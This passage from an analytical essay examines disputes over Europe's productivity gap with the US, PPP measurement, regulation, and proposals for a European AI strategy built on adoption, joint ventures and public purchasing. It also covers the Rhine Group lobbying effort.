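Luis returned to the subject in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, written with the French economists Aghion and Bergeaud. They argue that a chain of yearly PPP comparisons is no use for measuring growth, because the basis of comparison changes every year. They took the France–US parity of 1995 and updated it using each country's own inflation. The result tracked the official parity until about 2005, then diverged from it, and by 2024 the gap was 18 log points, or about 20%. In standard data, French output per hour grew by 0.85% a year and American by 1.93%.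 Converted at current PPPs, the rates include inflation and are almost equal, at 3.75% and 3.89%.

They also argue that the gap, about a point a year for three decades, is too large to be a measurement error. They also give the figure "close to eighteen log points", but a point a year would add up to about 30 over that period, so the 18 seems to be the drift in prices, which is a different quantity.

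Krugman, in *Europe Versus America: A Response to the Critics*, answered on 30 May that he had never disputed Europe's slower productivity growth and was asking what it means for living standards. He pointed to the Netherlands, where output per hour at current prices is slightly above the American level now, as it was in 2000. At constant 2020 prices, the Dutch were 25% ahead in 2000, which he thinks few people would have believed at the time. Aghion and his co-authors replied in a postscript that they were comfortable with that. The 25% lead reflects the same effect as the last row of the table above, because late prices make early American technology look cheap. The figure poorly describes how rich the two countries were in 2000, but this does not refute the finding that American output has since grown faster.

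Krugman's explanation also has a problem, because it relies on the weight of tech in the economy. Robert Inklaar, whose research Aghion and colleagues cite, found that much of the drift comes from the particular products statisticians price within each category, not from the weight they give each category. De Nardis (2026), in *Purchasing Power Parities or National Deflators*, also finds that the two methods give markedly different pictures of Italy's productivity relative to Germany and France, even though none of those countries has a Silicon Valley. Krugman had said he was open to other explanations, and in a July update, *European vs. U.S. Economic Performance* (2026), he added the difficulty of measuring growth when technology changes. He still held that most of the evidence was against relative decline.

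Statistics Denmark's guidance partly supports both sides. It warns that growth rates from current-PPP series do not reflect real growth, but it allows comparisons over time, with caution, when each country is shown relative to a common benchmark, which is how Krugman uses the series.

The economist Javier López Prol used a compromise, the Penn World Table's "chained" series, which update international prices over time and correct for inflation. Relative to the United States, living standards in Western and Southern Europe held steady from 2000 to 2023, but output per hour fell. Eastern Europe caught up strongly on both. Using the same output measure for individual countries, drthad found in *Complicated truth about European economic stagnation and living standards* that Germany and France roughly kept pace while Italy and the United Kingdom fell back.

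*On the US-EU Debate*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, rejects both measures. On the constant-price figures, the average American is over 60% richer than in 2000, but real median weekly earnings rose by only 10.5%. PPPs don't adjust well for quality, since even a Big Mac comes with a different sort of restaurant in Europe. These are fair reasons to be wary of precise figures, but not to ignore López Prol's results, which suggest that Krugman is closer to the truth about living standards and the Garicanos about productivity.

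### Whether regulation caused it

The productivity gap grew over three decades, so GDPR and the AI Act are too recent to explain most of it. Strict layoff rules are old enough, but they could explain a widening gap only if they became stricter or if risky projects became more important. Coatanlem and Coste argue that risky projects became more important, and note that Europe's share of the world's business research in technology fell from 22% to 9% in about 20 years.

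Krugman traces the American lead to clusters such as Silicon Valley, where firms gain from being near each other. The Garicanos agree, and quote his 1991 research to argue that the lead will reinforce itself. If they are right, repealing a European law would remove a burden on firms but would not create a cluster. Part of the slowdown may also have a benign cause. drthad cites work by Dew-Becker and Gordon, who found that after 1995 output per hour grew more slowly in the European countries where employment grew faster, perhaps because many of the new workers had fewer skills or less experience.

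Aghion and his co-authors blame fragmented markets, small firms, shallow capital markets and the slow spread of digital tools, and call these "policy choices, not fate". They may well be right, but their seven productivity series measure the gap without testing any of these causes. The GDPR studies do test a cause, and they find fewer deals, fewer apps and less stored data. Nobody in this dispute has worked out how much of the difference between 0.85% and 1.93% a year these effects could explain.

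## Proposals drawn from past cases, and how policymakers received them

It is hard to choose which remedy to try first without knowing how much each cause contributed to Europe's lag. For AI, the Substack has published two proposals that partly contradict each other. Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who sits on the board of an asset management company, published the earlier one, *The smart second mover*, in July 2025. They argue that Europe should stop trying to build the leading AI models and become very good at using them.

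Their premise is that AI models are becoming a commodity, with several companies selling models of similar quality, so that none can charge much more than its costs. They point to the collapsing price of a token, the fragment of text by which AI companies bill customers. If they are right, the profits will go to firms that build AI into factories, laboratories and offices. Europe has strong machinery, drug and car industries in which to do this, but its energy costs two to three times as much as America's, a serious handicap in building models. They compare Europe to 19th-century America and Germany, which took British technology and applied it on a larger scale.

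They also warn against an industry depending on someone else's platform. Their examples are European telecoms companies, which carry the data while American firms make the money, and hotels, which pay booking sites up to 30% of the bill. A reader objected that booking sites gave small hotels access to foreign guests, and that accommodation was the only European sector in which firms became more productive. If the reader is right, an industry can pay heavily for access to a platform and still gain from it.

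The strategy has five parts:

- deregulate, by removing the AI Act's rules for manufacturing and health care, loosening GDPR's limits on automated decisions, and reviewing products after release instead of approving them beforehand;
- make AI companies offer standard interfaces and portable data, so that customers can change supplier cheaply;
- pool anonymised data by industry, such as factory production data and patient records;
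- subsidise adoption through tax deductions and credits;
- test different ways of teaching in different countries, with randomised trials, and compare the results.

The legal details of the first measure are unreliable. They want to remove Article 6 of the AI Act, but it defines high-risk systems in every field, so removing it would also lift the duties on AI in hiring and policing. They attribute the logging and conformity-assessment duties to Article 52, but in the adopted law that article covers how the Commission classifies the largest general-purpose models.

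The second measure is itself a substantial new regulation, though it would fall mainly on American companies. As a precedent, they cite the EU payments law that made banks open their systems to other firms. They credit this law with creating a competitive financial technology sector, but give no figures. They also say Ireland's research tax credit helped make the country a technology hub, though its 12.5% corporate tax rate is at least as likely an explanation.

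### A tax that companies can pay in joint ventures

In 2026, Luis and Saa-Requejo concluded in *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* that their diagnosis had been right but their remedy incomplete. They had assumed that if Europe cleared away the rules, firms would appear to turn general-purpose models into products for hospitals or factories. They now want governments to help create this "implementation layer" through public purchasing and a new tax.

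They write that European governments spend hundreds of billions on defence, health, education and administration, and that this is up to half of GDP. The two figures conflict, since half of the EU's GDP is around €9 trillion. The larger figure resembles total public spending, much of which goes on pensions and benefits and can't be used to buy software, though the market they have in mind is still very large.

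The tax would apply to large digital companies, which could pay part of it by investing in joint ventures with European partners. Luis and Saa-Requejo argue that a company with a stake in a venture will want it to succeed. That is true, but the incentive is weaker than it sounds, because almost any venture leaves the company better off than paying cash. If a company owes €100 million and instead puts the money into a venture that turns out to be worth €20 million, it is €20 million better off than if it had paid the tax, even though the venture has wasted most of the money and the government has lost its revenue.

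A less generous rule would help. If each €100 invested cancelled only €50 of tax, a company would invest only when it expected the stake to be worth at least €50. The post doesn't specify the tax rate or the share of tax that companies could pay this way.

Public contracts are the other half of the plan. The EU would set common technical standards, and individual hospitals, schools, tax offices and army units would choose what to buy. Joint ventures that win contracts would have to hire, train and keep engineers in Europe. They would also have to let customers replace the AI model inside a product without losing data or retraining staff, which the authors think a hospital could do in a day. The technical connection might take that long, but AI for diagnosis is usually part of a medical device, and its maker may need a new safety assessment before changing the model.

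### Chinese car ventures

The precedent for the joint ventures is China's car policy of 1994. A foreign company that wanted to make cars in China had to find a Chinese partner and could own at most 50% of the business. Import duties had reached 260% in the mid-1980s and stayed prohibitive through the 1990s, so there was no other way into the market. Volkswagen, General Motors, Toyota and Peugeot all accepted these terms.

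The government wanted its state-owned carmakers to learn to design engines and cars, but they mostly didn't. The foreign partners handed over blueprints but kept the engineering skill to themselves, and the state firms lived comfortably on the profits from foreign models. He Guangyuan, who was industry minister in 1994, said in 2012 that the arrangement was "like opium".

Luis and Saa-Requejo think the policy worked in another way. According to the research firm J.D. Power, Chinese models had 65% more faults than joint-venture models in 2001 and 33% more in 2014. Bai and colleagues, in a 2025 paper the post cites, trace two ways knowledge spread. Workers left joint ventures for the Chinese firms affiliated with them, and suppliers that had learned to meet foreign standards sold the same parts to independent Chinese companies. When electric cars took off, the winners were independents such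 as BYD, Geely and NIO, and the joint ventures lost much of their market.

The post makes the stronger claim that the independents could not have existed without the suppliers the policy created. The fall in faults cannot establish this, because Chinese carmakers had other reasons to improve over those 13 years, including competition with each other. The evidence on workers and suppliers is stronger, but it shows only that the ventures helped.

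Europe would also have much less leverage than China had. China could keep foreign cars out, but an American AI company can serve a European hospital over the internet, and under the proposal it could just pay the tax. The supplier channel may hardly apply to AI. A car contains thousands of parts that local firms can learn to make, whereas an AI product for hospitals depends mostly on a model, computing power and data. The remaining channel is workers changing jobs. One reader pointed out that public employees do this less often than private ones, but the engineers in question would mostly work for the joint ventures. A bigger worry is that if Europe has few firms of this kind, many of the best engineers may leave for American ones.

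The proposal has a good answer to the problem of the blueprints. An engineer who builds a tool for hospitals has to learn how to clean medical records and reorganise the work of a ward, and an American partner cannot easily keep that knowledge from its own staff. The European partners would also have to put in their own money and face competition, which the Chinese state firms did not.

### Ukrainian drones

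Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. By 2025 it had more than 500, making four million drones a year. Luis and Saa-Requejo attribute this growth to how the government bought drones. The defence ministry committed more than $2.5 billion to Ukrainian manufacturers in 2024 and 2025. Commanders could order what worked from certified makers, directly or through an online marketplace called Brave1. Brave1 also gave out more than 540 grants, averaging about $93,000 and totalling $50 million, so small teams could build and test a prototype.

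The two authors concede that war is a "huge obstacle" to applying this elsewhere, because war overcomes bureaucratic resistance and a commander whose life depends on a drone has every reason to choose a good one. They expect feedback in a hospital to be slower than on a battlefield but faster than through a central purchasing agency.

Decentralised buying works best where the buyer can judge quality quickly and switch products easily. A military unit can see within days whether a drone hits its target, and if it doesn't, the unit can order another model next time. A school may need years to find out whether an AI tutor helps, and by then its teachers and records will be tied to the product. Software for processing tax forms probably meets both conditions, but the quality of software that advises on cancer treatment can't be judged quickly.

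The case is also hard to reconcile with the authors' claim that Ukraine kept its market open. The state let new firms challenge old ones, but it strongly protected them all from foreign competition. It bought 96% of its first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, from domestic producers. The industry still depends on the state, since private investment of a little over $100 million a year is small compared with the defence ministry's orders. Nobody yet knows how many of the 500 firms would survive if the war ended.

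### Fable and the argument against industrial policy

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. Two days after the withdrawal, Pieter Garicano and Grimm, his colleague at *Works in Progress*, argued against the conclusion it seemed to prove for Europeans who wanted their own models, that they could not rely on America.

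They note that the government seems to have wanted to shut off Fable, one of Anthropic's models, for everyone, including Americans, and to have chosen export controls as the easiest way to do it. They expect later restrictions to be narrower. They add that becoming a major customer gives Europe some protection, because American companies will lobby against losing European sales, as the chipmaker Nvidia has lobbied to sell to China. That is plausible, although Anthropic's commercial interests did not prevent Fable's withdrawal.

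Garicano and Grimm's case against a European model is mainly about money. Meta will spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than the $114 billion Germany spends on defence, and is still failing to catch up. In 2005 France and Germany set out to build a rival to Google called Quaero. They disagreed, the Germans left to start their own project, and both efforts were over by 2013. Garicano and Grimm also draw on development history. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports, while Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich through world trade. The contrast is less clear than they suggest, since South Korea kept foreign cars out for years while its own carmakers learned the trade.

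Under both AI strategies, Europe would not race to build the leading model, and European firms would adopt AI fast. The line in the June post that "the second mover earns nothing" is less of a contradiction than it looks, because it refers to companies that build second-best models, and Luis and Saa-Requejo also advise against building them.

Luis and Saa-Requejo want public buyers to prefer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wherever they are good enough. They expect open-weight models to stay only a few months behind the best models. Garicano and Grimm doubt that weaker models can substitute for the best ones. After using Fable, they found Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 "painful to use", and they argue that a small advantage can decide who wins in law, finance or a job application. They also report that Mistral, the leading French AI company, had less than 1% of Anthropic's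 revenue.

The first piece of evidence is the impression of two demanding users. The second shows that customers will pay for better models, but it understates the use of open ones, which people can run without paying the developer. Both sides are probably right about different kinds of work. A hospital sorting its letters may not need the best model, but a law firm fighting a rival that has it probably does. If much of the valuable work is like the law firm's, the suppliers of the best models can keep their prices high, and European implementation firms will earn less than Luis hopes. Garicano and Grimm acknowledge that progress could slow and let others catch up.

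The posts also conflict on policy. Asked whether their plan is industrial policy, Luis and Saa-Requejo reply "Of course", whereas the June post rejects industrial policy. The sharpest disagreement is over tax. Luis proposes a new tax on large digital companies. Pieter and his co-author write that American firms avoid building their biggest data centres in Europe partly because they fear "extractive taxes" once they have committed the money. Luis's tax would not fall on data centres as such, but it is unlikely to reassure investors who already fear new taxes. Other obstacles may matter more. Every European data centre company that Pieter and his co-author interviewed said nobody would build at scale without subsidies, partly because of power prices.

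### A manifesto for a narrower EU

In November 2025, between the two second-mover posts, Luis Garicano published *The Constitution of Innovation* with Bengt Holmström, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Nicolas Petit, a legal scholar. *The Constitution of Innovation* argues that the EU should pursue a single goal, economic prosperity, and leave other matters to national governments. They say this needs no new treaty. The EU would concentrate on trade, competition and the free movement of goods, services, capital and workers, and enforce those rules properly, since the Commission now brings 75% fewer infringement cases than a decade ago. A product considered safe enough to sell in Lisbon could also be sold in Berlin. They cite GDPR and the AI Act as laws that hurt European firms more than their rivals.

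In *About 'The Constitution of Innovation'*, Mantelero (2025), a law professor in Turin, called the manifesto "largely anecdotal". Mantelero sees no evidence that the EU's many goals caused the fragmentation of its market, and notes that the main study cited against GDPR covers less than a year after the law took effect. Later work supports that study's main finding, which somewhat weakens the second objection. The first is harder to answer, because the manifesto's figures are consistent with the EU doing too much or doing too little to override national rules. Mantelero also objects that growth does not by itself bring rights or democracy, and that EU law requires balancing growth with both.

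### Officials, Draghi and the Rhine Group

It is unclear whether any EU official has publicly cited the Substack or replied to it. Officials have taken some of the same positions, such as Draghi's call for a pause and the delay of the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus. This is weak evidence of influence, because Draghi's report had criticised Europe's technology laws before most of the posts appeared.

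On competition policy, Draghi wanted looser merger rules so that European companies could grow, and he argued that low telecom prices had held back investment. Silicon Continent's *What Draghi gets wrong* defended the existing rules, pointing out that Europeans pay about €15 a month for mobile service and Americans €43. But the new competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, was instructed to review the merger guidelines along the lines Draghi proposed.

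Draghi and Luis have worked together despite that dispute. Eurometal's *Draghi and European business leaders launch lobby group to revive competitiveness agenda* reported that they launched the Rhine Group on 24 August 2026 to push for reform. Draghi co-chairs it with Patrick Collison, who heads Pieter's employer, Stripe, and Luis is executive director. Rhine Group's *Members* lists Holmström, Saa-Requejo and Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI. Luis therefore has direct access to at least one person with an official role in AI policy. This access is evidence of his own standing, which he owes to his long career as well as to the newsletter.

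Alemanno (2026), in *Whose Europe Is Draghi's Rhine Group Building?*, objected that the group, a closed forum, was treating political conflicts as problems for experts. Its members include bankers and executives who could profit from its advice, while trade unions and consumers have no comparable presence, and Collison sits on Meta's board. Only one of the 54 original members came from a country that joined the EU in 2004 or later. Two Polish researchers also criticised this imbalance in WBJ's *Europeans thinking about the future of continent, but Poles not invited* (2026). By 7 September the group had added four people with ties to Romania, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Four new members join Mario Draghi's Rhine Group* (2026). They are an economist and three people from technology or defence companies, so their addition does not address the complaint about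 unions and consumers.

The Irish Times opinion piece *Europe does not need Patrick Collison to fix it* (2026) argued that Collison has no democratic mandate and mistakes regulation for Europe's only constraint, when the deeper one is that power is split among member states. The second criticism applies less to Luis, who complained in Il Foglio's *The bicycle belongs to Draghi* that governments divide the market by adding national rules to European ones. Removing those rules would still require governments to give up power, and the European Policy Centre's *Europe does not need more recommendations to enhance competitiveness* doubts that another group can persuade them.

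The group planned its first session for 20–23 September in Baden-Baden, according to *Rhine Group, sessione inaugurale dal 20 al 23 settembre a Baden-Baden* (Contu, 2026). It sends members research papers beforehand and meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it. It did not appear to have published a paper or an account of the meeting by early December.
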